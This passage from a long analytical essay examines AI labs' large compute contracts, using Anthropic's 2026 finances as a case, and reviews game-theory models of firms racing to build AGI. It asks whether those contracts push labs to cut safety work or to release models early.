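However, even a monopolist might commit early if customers were already waiting. In the ordering example, suppose the lab has no rivals and can always buy another 200 units later, but loses some of the extra sales while it waits for them to arrive. If it would lose more than about 44% of those sales, it should order all 300 units early. For example, if the high demand lasts four years and the late capacity takes two years to arrive, the lab loses half of the extra sales, so it should order early.

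Recent events support this objection. Anthropic had to turn down business in the spring of 2026, and Carpinelli and colleagues consider a capacity shortfall a serious danger for AI firms because it could make their services worse and less reliable. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft describe hardware scarcity as a hard limit on growth that companies can't simply remove by spending more (*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, 2026).

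A monopolist would lose less by making customers wait, though, because they couldn't go to a competitor. It would also worry that adding capacity would lower its own prices. *AI for AI* (2026) models a single investor building power capacity for data centres. The investor builds mainly when supply is short and demand is high, then slows down because each addition reduces the revenue from the capacity it already owns. A sole AI company would probably have built quickly during the shortage of 2026. It would have had much less reason to sign contracts for the 2030s, so Sequoia's argument is strongest for the longest commitments.

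### What a large mistake costs

In the ordering example, the lab can survive a loss of 50. Suppose instead that ordering 300 units and selling only 100 would bankrupt it, at an additional cost of 150. The large order would then earn an average of only 125, less than the 150 from ordering 100, even if the lab couldn't buy more later. A rich cloud company with the same forecast would still order 300. Sequoia's essay suggests that overbuilding may appeal to the largest companies partly because smaller ones can't afford the write-offs.

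The lab can also order an amount between the minimum and the full 300 units. If it orders 250, it breaks even when demand is low and earns 375 when demand is high, for an average of 187.5 with no risk of bankruptcy. Unless capacity is likely to be available later, a lab that fears bankruptcy should trim its order rather than cut it to the minimum. It should order the full 300 only if it puts the chance of high demand above about 73%.

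Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order the compute to support that revenue a year or two ahead, and $1 trillion of compute a year for five years would cost $5 trillion. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, there was "no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. Anthropic would also go bankrupt, he said, if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold or if the growth came a year late. He therefore bought enough compute for strong growth but not for a tenfold increase, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

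The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that buying $1 trillion of compute a year would be much more valuable if a competitor was doing the same. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. His answer is reasonable if the competitor is another lab that depends on investors' money, but weaker if it is Google, which has a large, profitable advertising business to fall back on.

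Both of the dangers Amodei described have turned out to be real. Anthropic ran short of compute because its revenue grew so quickly. Revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and one more quarter like that would bring it close to the $100 billion he had thought possible but not planned for. But even if revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would be running at only about $440 billion a year in the last quarter of 2027, and a lab that had ordered $1 trillion of compute for that year would be in serious trouble.

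### Research as a buffer

A lab with more compute than it needs to serve customers can use the excess to train better models. In the interview, Amodei explained labs' profits by saying that a lab first decides how much compute to buy, customer demand then determines how much of it goes to serving customers, and research gets the rest. His example was a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns $150 billion by using half of it to serve customers. The other two rows below apply the same ratio of revenue to customer-serving compute at lower and higher demand.

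| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

On this account, a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. The lab can use surplus compute for research, but that won't cover the current year's costs. Amodei also thought that research had diminishing returns, so a lab already spending $50 billion on it might gain more by spending the next $20 billion on something else.

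Anthropic's own figures don't fit Amodei's account neatly. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on computing and infrastructure for research. It was rationing customers' compute at the time, which suggests that the shortage was partly a choice. Its third-quarter loss doesn't fit the account either, because the loss came largely from ordering too little compute earlier and paying more for it later.

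### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend far more with its suppliers than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn counted $475 billion of cloud commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus, about 44 times the $10.8 billion that its customers had committed to spend as of June. The customers' commitments equaled less than two months of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

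The ratio makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. The cloud commitments run for up to ten years, and the $10.8 billion leaves out expected sales to customers who pay only for what they use. These customers have mostly been buying more. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, together accounting for 74% of revenue. But about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from five customers, so a few customers' decisions could change revenue substantially.

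If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would almost cover the $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year after September 2026, but from October 2027 the obligations average $117 billion a year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still has most of the $141 billion it has raised. By a rough calculation, that money could cover the gap between revenue and obligations until about the spring of 2030, or until late 2028 if revenue fell by half. Wages and other costs would make the money run out sooner, while new funding or easier contract terms would make it last longer. A one-year delay in demand is therefore unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic on the contracts it has signed, but a lasting fall in revenue could.

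### How quickly a model loses its market

The value of waiting also depends on what a lab loses while it waits. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly AI models lose customers to newer ones, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to almost any lab's models and switch between them by changing one line of code.

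The researchers reconstructed weekly sales from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings and matched them with prices and test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Their data cover 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. They focused on 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable tenth of models available when it launched. They tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue for a year, starting in its fourth week to give customers time to adopt it.

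The typical frontier version lost half its share in the next 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20. After a year, about 4% of that share remained. A trained model doesn't wear out, so the researchers looked at which other models had gained the lost share. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of it, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers treat one developer's models as substitutes for one another.

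These are shares of a marketplace that was growing very fast. The marketplace's revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8% less in dollars than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest labs' revenue, the fall would have been 67–78%. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts aren't in the data and probably change models more slowly. How fast share declines also depends on the use, with a half-life of nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play.

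By the researchers' formula, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share within a year. A lab therefore can't put off all its training until demand becomes clearer, because by then it may have few customers left. But losing share this quickly also limits what a lab can gain by getting ahead. If a frontier model loses half its share in three months, a rival that falls behind this year can win customers back next year with a better model, provided it can still get the compute to train one.

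Zhang and colleagues estimate that the data, methods and other know-how a developer carries into its next models lose roughly 40–50% of their value a year, while a single model version loses 96%. The slower loss helps explain why labs keep investing even though each model has so little time to repay its cost. For example, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would need to be earning about $3 billion a year within a month of launch to repay that amount.

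### Too much investment or too little

Although investments lose their value this fast, Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little in better models, at least if each lab takes its rivals' plans as given.

When a lab improves its model, some of its new revenue comes at the expense of rival labs. That revenue is a gain for the lab but not for society, so it encourages too much investment. But customers also get more value from the improvement than they pay for, and because the lab can't collect that extra value, it has too little incentive to invest. The researchers estimate that the first effect is about 74% as large as the second. In their simplified market, three labs have 27% each, and free, small and other models have the remaining 19%. A lab that improves its model draws customers from the other 73% of the market, but only 54 percentage points belong to rival labs whose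 profits suffer, and 54 divided by 73 is 0.74.

This method always gives an answer below one if some customers use the free and small models, so the data determine only the size of the shortfall. Using other estimates of how sensitive customers are to price gave results between 0.15 and 0.89. A second model, in which labs respond to one another's releases, also implied a shortfall. These results exclude harm to people outside the market, such as catastrophic risk, and they concern investment in models, not data centres. Labs could be investing too little in better models while cloud companies order hardware too early, and the early orders are closer to Sequoia's complaint.

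*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper from Georgetown University, argues that companies are overspending on hardware. The consulting firm Bain had estimated that by 2030 AI companies would earn $800 billion a year less than they need to pay for their capital expenditure. The Georgetown paper raises that estimate to more than $1.5 trillion because it assumes that AI chips last one to three years, while companies spread the chips' cost over five or six. According to Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft, Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave spread the cost over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period to five years for part of its equipment in 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI.

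The profit from ordering early depends heavily on how long chips last. In the ordering example, each unit beyond the first 100 earns an average of 0.25 if the lab orders it early. That gain would disappear if compute cost 1.25 instead of 1. If chips were the whole cost, it would rise to 1.25 if they lasted 4.8 years instead of the expected six.

The evidence that AI chips have a useful life of three years or less is thin. The paper relies partly on an unnamed Google engineer, who estimated that heavily used chips fail within one to two years, or three at most. It also notes that Nvidia's GB200 chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100 chips introduced two years earlier. But an owner will keep using an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to power and maintain, and in 2026 customers still paid well for older chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened Colossus 1 in 2024,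 and Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site two years later. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, so it seems to expect the chips to stay useful for about that long.

These contracts, however, date from a shortage. If compute became plentiful, customers would move to the newest chips, and many old ones might no longer be worth running. Chips' useful lives would then be shortest when demand was low, so estimates that assume a fixed life would understate the loss from an oversized order.

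Two of the Georgetown paper's other predictions have held up less well. The paper predicted that AI capabilities would level off, but Zhang and colleagues found that the frontier was still advancing quickly in 2026. It also predicted that early leaders would keep their customers because switching would be too difficult. But on the OpenRouter marketplace, a new frontier model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models about a week after it arrives. Lock-in is more plausible for the large companies missing from those data, which may need months to test and approve a new model.

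Earlier investment booms show that a technology can succeed while many of its investors lose money. In the 1840s British investors financed more railways than the traffic could support, and many lost heavily, but trains used the lines for generations. Around 2000 telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell, and after the crash new owners bought it cheaply and put it to use. Wang and Chen see AI similarly, as a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. As of May 2026, they thought the most fragile parts were highly valued private labs, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, while the leading chip makers had large earnings to support their share prices.

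The Georgetown paper argues that an AI crash would help newcomers less than the telecoms crash did, because the surplus chips would be obsolete before anyone could build a business on them. This is probably true of the chips, but a failed project would also leave behind land, buildings, substations and a grid connection, which last much longer and can take years to obtain. A company that had waited could buy such a site cheaply and fill it with new chips, if it had kept enough customers and money to survive until then.

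## Racing while the technology's risks are uncertain

A company that builds too many data centres mostly loses its own money and its lenders', but one that releases a dangerous AI system could also harm its rivals and people who never used it. For more than a decade, researchers have modelled whether competition makes developers take that risk before they know how large it is. Their models mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The models don't include compute contracts, but they can be used to work out where a contract would matter.

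### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the model that most later work builds on. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. A team gets less from a rival's safe win if it has more enmity, meaning that it minds losing to the rival more.

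Suppose two teams are racing and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. That chance falls to 60% if enmity is only 0.5, or to 50% if enmity stays at 1 but the lead grows to 0.5.

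In this model, a leader therefore has more room to be careful when it adds compute, and less when a follower uses extra compute to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to win.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Later models allow teams to respond in this way, but they reach different conclusions about whether that is enough to stop a race.

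### A loss that leader and follower share

The most pessimistic result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are developing AGI. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, takes most or all of a prize *V*. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer the same loss *D*. The chance that it is safe, *π*, rises with the time spent on safety research. If the follower's share of the prize is *S*, the expected payoffs are:

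- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), whatever the size of *D*. Tan concludes that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter the players. He uses "suicide region" for cases where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger *D* expands this region because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk but not the prize needed to start the race. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect peace to continue.

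To see how much that contrast matters, suppose the expected prize is 100, deployment costs 20, the expected shared loss from a deployment is 150, and the follower gets no share of the prize.

| What happens | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | 100 − 20 − 150 = −70 |
| Its rival deploys first | −150 |
| Neither deploys | 0 |

Tan compares the first two rows. Leading is better by 80, and would be even if the loss were 1,500. But both firms would do best if neither deployed, and the loss does affect the comparison between deploying and both firms waiting.

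A firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the firm is sure to be first if it deploys now, and believes its rival will deploy with probability *q* if the firm waits. Waiting is then worth −150*q*, so the firm should deploy now only if *q* is above 70/150, or about 47%. If the rival might deploy at the same moment, leaving the firm only an even chance of being first, the threshold rises to about 64%.

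In this version, the size of the catastrophe matters. If the expected loss doubles to 300, the threshold rises from 47% to 73%, and at a loss of 1,500 it is 95%. Only a firm that is certain its rival will deploy can ignore the loss. This weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is, would do little to slow the race. A warning shot could slow firms that aren't sure their rivals will deploy.

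Tan assumes near-certainty, because he treats the rival's acceleration as given once a race has started. One reason to accept this is that waiting may only postpone the race, so each firm tries to pre-empt the other, as in commercial competition, even though they share the danger. Suppose safety research lowers the expected loss by 20 every six months. Once the loss is down to 50, a firm gains a net 30 by deploying first, so both try. With an even chance of being first, each expects −10. Six months earlier, when the loss is 70, a firm would gain 10 by deploying, so it would rather do that than wait. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step back to 150, where a firm expects −70 from deploying immediately and −90 from waiting for the next period's race.

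This chain of reasoning fails if safety research progresses fast enough. In the example, if the expected loss fell by more than 40 between one opportunity to deploy and the next, both firms would prefer to wait. The reasoning also fails if the firms believe deployment will never be worth the risk. Tan's conclusion is therefore most convincing for firms that expect AGI to become worth deploying soon, think safety research is progressing slowly, and could each deploy at almost any time.

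### How a compute contract changes the choice

A visible compute commitment can start a race by changing what a rival believes. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will deploy. It waits, because its expected payoff is −60 from waiting and −70 from deploying. The rival then signs a contract for several gigawatts, and the firm raises its estimate to 55%. The payoff from waiting falls to −82.5, so the firm deploys, although neither company's system has become any safer. The commitment here makes the other firm deploy sooner, whereas in Dixit's model a visible commitment made the other firm hold back.

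The contract also changes the signing firm's position. Suppose the whole deployment cost of 20 is for compute that the firm must now pay for whether or not it deploys. Mutual waiting then costs it 20 and following costs it 170, while leading still costs 70. Its threshold falls from 47% to about 33%. A rival that reads the contract can work this out, which gives it another reason to expect a deployment.

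But if existing customers would pay 20 to use the same capacity, the firm can recover its money while it waits, and the threshold returns to 47%. So the pressure to deploy is greatest when the ordinary market for AI services is weak and the firm can't sublet its chips.

A firm's threshold also depends on how careful it thinks it is compared with its rival. If it expects a loss of 150 from its own deployment and 200 from its rival's, its threshold is 35%. If it always expects the rival's system to be a third more dangerous, the threshold never rises above 75%, however large the catastrophe. Tan calls the extra motive this belief gives a firm to rush the "saviour premium" and cites statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman to show that it influences real labs. Two labs that each believe the other is more dangerous may both rush, though at least one of them must be wrong.

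### When holding back is stable

Other researchers find that rivals can restrain themselves without outside enforcement. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Reaching AGI first is worth *A* and reaching it second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a probability *x*, less than half, of being first.

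Restraint is stable if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is smaller than *c*, where *A* and *B* are the values of first and second place, *x* is the chance that a country keeping to the normal pace beats an accelerating rival, and *c* is the shared cost. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and *x* is 25%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of 80, or 20. If the shared cost is less than 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back.

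If the cost is more than 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other can't avoid the cost and may as well try to win. The countries then have a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view of a race between states to build superintelligence, which they call a "trust dilemma", and they think cooperation is achievable.

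In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries earn money from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if a careful developer earns more in the meantime than one that abandons restraint. A lab with many paying customers may therefore have less reason to take risks, provided it can slow down without losing those customers.

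Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. But companies can race to build capacity and still be willing to hold back a dangerous system if others do the same. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Executives risk little by making such statements publicly. Still, if the two men were sincere, both labs would rather everyone waited than take the lead, but they don't trust their rivals to wait.

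### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh, who report those remarks, examine where such confidence could come from. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the danger disappears once both have stopped.

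If each firm immediately sees the other stop, competition makes the technology more dangerous but doesn't lead to an endless race. The firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. Suppose the rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. With the profit figures in one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 years and competing firms after 3.5 years at the latest.

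This limit can disappear when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival keeps developing the technology, so the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs.

Distrust can do more harm when each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling ever to stop. In another of the paper's examples, disaster arrives after an average of 12 months of further development, and a firm takes an average of 24 months to learn that its rival has stopped. Neither firm stops if each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%. By the paper's formulas, that threshold rises to about 38% if disaster takes 20 months on average. Firms therefore need less trust to stop when the technology is more dangerous, so greater danger makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's result.

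When two firms have limited trust in each other, faster detection doesn't always help, because each may then prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

Stopping development protects the firms less if existing systems remain dangerous afterward. Fudenberg and Koh find that raising this background risk by the same amount at every stage can prolong the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

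### Pacing development to safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which safety research can catch up with the technology. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid the danger by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

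Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 40% and lowers its rival's by about 20%. Suppose also that safety research moves at half the firms' full speed and that the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers. The last column gives the longest time that new models can stay hidden before a firm would do better by racing in secret.

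| Disaster rate while ahead of safety research | Stable outcomes if firms see everything | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing | None |
| 11% a year | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
| 15% a year | Racing or pacing | About 4 years |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing | Any |

These firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a disaster rate of 9% a year even though a disaster would harm everyone else far more. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 4% and 8%, because a firm would gain less by racing ahead of that research.

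Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. When new models are hidden, constant racing is also possible at every disaster rate in the table. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can observe a lab's unreleased models, such as the nonprofit METR. A compute contract is a poor substitute because it shows how much capacity a lab will have but not what models the lab has already built.

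Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a direct cost of development. This assumption is more realistic for a lab that must pay for its compute even when the compute is idle than for one that can save money by slowing down and returning chips. Large take-or-pay contracts bring labs closer to the assumption and make racing more attractive, unless the labs can use the capacity for something else.

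### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make second place worth more. A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would do this by having companies promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. If the follower in the earlier example received 30 of the prize, leading would be worth −100 and following −120, and a firm would deploy only if it thought its rival was more than 83% likely to deploy. If the follower received 40, leading and following would be equally bad, so the firm would have no reason to rush even if it were certain that its rival would deploy.

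Tan's stricter goal is that nobody should deploy unless the prize is worth more than the cost and both players' losses combined. In the example, the prize would have to be at least 320. A firm would begin to prefer leading at that point only if the follower's share were nearly half.

His other remedy is to penalize the firm that deploys but not its rival. An expected penalty of 80 would make leading as bad as following. Even a penalty of 30 would raise the belief threshold from 47% to 67%. To meet Tan's stricter goal, the penalty for an unsafe system would have to be twice the loss each player suffers. He concedes that nobody could post that much collateral for a global catastrophe, so he treats the figure as something to move toward and thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive.

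A penalty imposed after a catastrophe can't deter developers if nobody would survive to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers put money in escrow or buy catastrophe bonds before deployment, and forfeit the money if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. This differs slightly from his calculation, which charges the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe. A penalty charged for every uncertified deployment could be smaller and have the same effect. The rule also depends on it being hard to get a certificate for an unsafe system.

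Ordinary law may already have part of this effect. If 50 of the expected loss of 150 fell only on the company that deployed, through lawsuits and lost customers, the expected loss from following would drop from 150 to 100, and the threshold would rise to 70%. The cancellation argument applies fully only to disasters that hurt the company responsible no more than its rivals.

Prize-sharing may also be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that the winner gains decisive power over everyone else. It is unclear who could then make the winner hand over half the prize. The clause would be easiest to enforce if the winner had only a modest advantage, but it would also be least necessary in that case.

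Tan also considers letting rivals monitor each other's compute and safety tests. A leader that can see its rival is years behind can take time to be careful. But a firm that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### From more compute to a dangerous deployment

A compute contract gives a rival reason to expect a dangerous deployment only if it is likely that the buyer will use the new capacity to train a much more capable model rather than to serve customers, that the model will be dangerous, and that the buyer will release it before finishing its safety work.

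A rival could easily misread a contract like Anthropic's deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1, which let Anthropic raise its customers' usage limits. Suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival will deploy at 40%, and would raise it to 70% if it knew that the rival's new chips were for training a risky system. If the firm thinks there is only a 20% chance that they are, its estimate rises to 46%, just below the threshold at which it would stop waiting.

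Labs use much of their compute for research, as Anthropic's spending showed. That research could include tests that delay a release as well as training that makes one possible. To judge what a rival's contract means for safety, a firm would need to know how the rival divides its compute between testing and training.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together devote more to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

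Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on risk depends on the number of firms and reverses at the same cut-off. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because they let firms do more safety work while also moving faster. The authors also told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

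If this is right, a compute commitment could affect safety in two ways. It could provide capacity for more safety work in a market with few labs. It could also leave fewer labs in that market if newcomers can't get chips, which would be bad for customers but might reduce the danger. Both effects depend on the remaining labs using the capacity for safety, and a compute contract alone doesn't require them to.

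### Evidence for the assumptions

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything because AGI would improve itself and give its owner economic and military dominance. Today's market provides no evidence of so large an advantage. Frontier models soon lose customers to rivals' newer models, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. AGI might create such an advantage, but nobody has observed this yet. Still, a firm that believes second place is worthless will race just as hard even if it is wrong.

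Tan's main case also assumes that the danger is the same whoever deploys first. This simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to be true when labs differ in skill, testing and willingness to delay. If the more careful lab is ahead, its lead could reduce the danger, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But outsiders can't easily tell which lab is more careful, and each lab has an interest in claiming to be.

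The main models of Tan, Abraham et al., and Fudenberg and Koh all have two players. Tan points out that the shared loss still cancels between any two players in a larger group. But a firm with several rivals has more reason to expect at least one of them to deploy. In the example, if four rivals each have an independent 15% chance of deploying, there is a 48% chance that at least one will, just above the firm's threshold. A two-player model therefore probably understates how hard restraint would be among five frontier labs, even if most of them are cautious.

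There is little direct evidence that racing reduces safety effort. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, after the team's two leaders resigned. He also cites reports that departing safety researchers thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence. These accounts fit the models, but they come mainly from one company and don't show how much safety work the company did before and after. Tan also notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of its dangers, but rising demand for AI would explain that equally well.

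There is better data on a different kind of race, in which scientists compete to be first to publish the structures of proteins. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this field, where a public database records objective measures of each result's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists worked out their structures faster and less carefully. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. In a companion study, teams that came second still received about 45% of the citations, and scientists expected a bigger penalty for coming second than the data showed.

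Competition can therefore make people rush, and they can overestimate what they lose by coming second. But a poor protein structure doesn't threaten the scientist who publishes it, so this research can't show how labs behave when they fear for their own survival.

To find out whether compute commitments make rival AI labs rush, researchers would need records of how long each lab tested its models before release, how much compute it gave to safety work, and which releases it delayed. They could then check whether testing became shorter after a rival's compute contract became public, and whether it became shorter after the rival released a strong new model. If it became shorter only after the model release, that would suggest that labs rush because they are losing customers, and that compute commitments add little to the race.

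## Whether fixed obligations make it harder to slow down

A lab that slows down for safety still has to pay for its compute. It could want to stop, and trust its rivals to stop too, yet be unable to afford it. The argument that large compute contracts push labs toward unsafe releases has four premises:

1. The lab owes its suppliers fixed payments whether or not it uses the compute.
2. Its revenue depends on releasing new models.
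3. Its cash would soon run out without that revenue.
4. It can't escape the payments or raise the money elsewhere.

If all four are true, a lab that discovers a danger in its new model will be under pressure to release it anyway.

The first premise is true of Anthropic's largest cloud contracts. The exits that Sean lists, for a supplier's breach or late delivery, don't cover a lab that stops for safety. Fixed costs helped Anthropic while it grew. It spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), because revenue grew faster than its committed capacity. If revenue fell, that share would rise. Compute took about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it would take about $1.16 if revenue halved and the bill stayed the same.

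Anthropic's prospectus partly supports the second premise. In a passage quoted by Kahn, Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Labs have other ways to grow besides releasing new models, but a lab that stops releasing them soon loses customers to rivals.

### Real pressure and the sunk-cost fallacy

An executive who wants to release a model because the company has already paid for the chips is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. The money is spent either way, so it is no reason to release the model or hold it back. Fixed obligations can still rationally change the decision.

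Suppose a finished model would bring in $20 million and use $15 million of compute. The lab expects a release to cost it another $12 million in lawsuits and lost trust. That figure excludes the harm to everyone else, which the lab doesn't pay for.

| The lab's position | Its gain from releasing instead of waiting |
|---|---|
| It pays for compute only when it uses it | −$7 million |
| It must pay anyway, and the compute would sit idle | $8 million |
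| It must pay anyway, but could rent the compute out for $15 million | −$7 million |
| The compute would sit idle, and without the sale the lab would go bankrupt and lose a business worth $50 million | $58 million |

If the lab has idle compute, running the new model costs nothing extra, so a release that would have lost money becomes profitable. The threat of bankruptcy increases the gain from releasing by much more. But if the lab has enough cash to cover its bill, it gains the same $8 million from releasing whether it owes $15 million or $1.5 billion.

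The possibility of bankruptcy also gives owners less reason to worry about danger, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If a lab is about to fail anyway, its owners have little left to lose from a risky release that might save it.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, or about $17.7 billion a quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was slightly less than that, at $16.956 billion in the amended prospectus, according to Rijo, or $16.8 billion in early reports. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments.

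That total is out of date. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, most of them suppliers. This money would bring its reserves to about $249.5 billion before fees.

If Anthropic's revenue had fallen by half on 1 October, to about $8.5 billion a quarter, paying its compute obligations alone would have used up $9.2 billion of its reserves each quarter, assuming those obligations stayed constant. Staff and other expenses would have added about $5.7 billion a quarter, based on third-quarter operating costs minus the $9.9 billion compute bill and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The compute obligations also rise from October 2027, to an average of about $29.3 billion a quarter until the end of 2030.

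| Assumptions | Reserves on 30 September | With the November share sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue halves, level obligations, no other costs | 3.6 years | 6.8 years |
| Revenue halves, level obligations, other costs | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Revenue halves, rising obligations, no other costs | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Revenue halves, rising obligations, other costs | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Revenue stays level, rising obligations, other costs | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |

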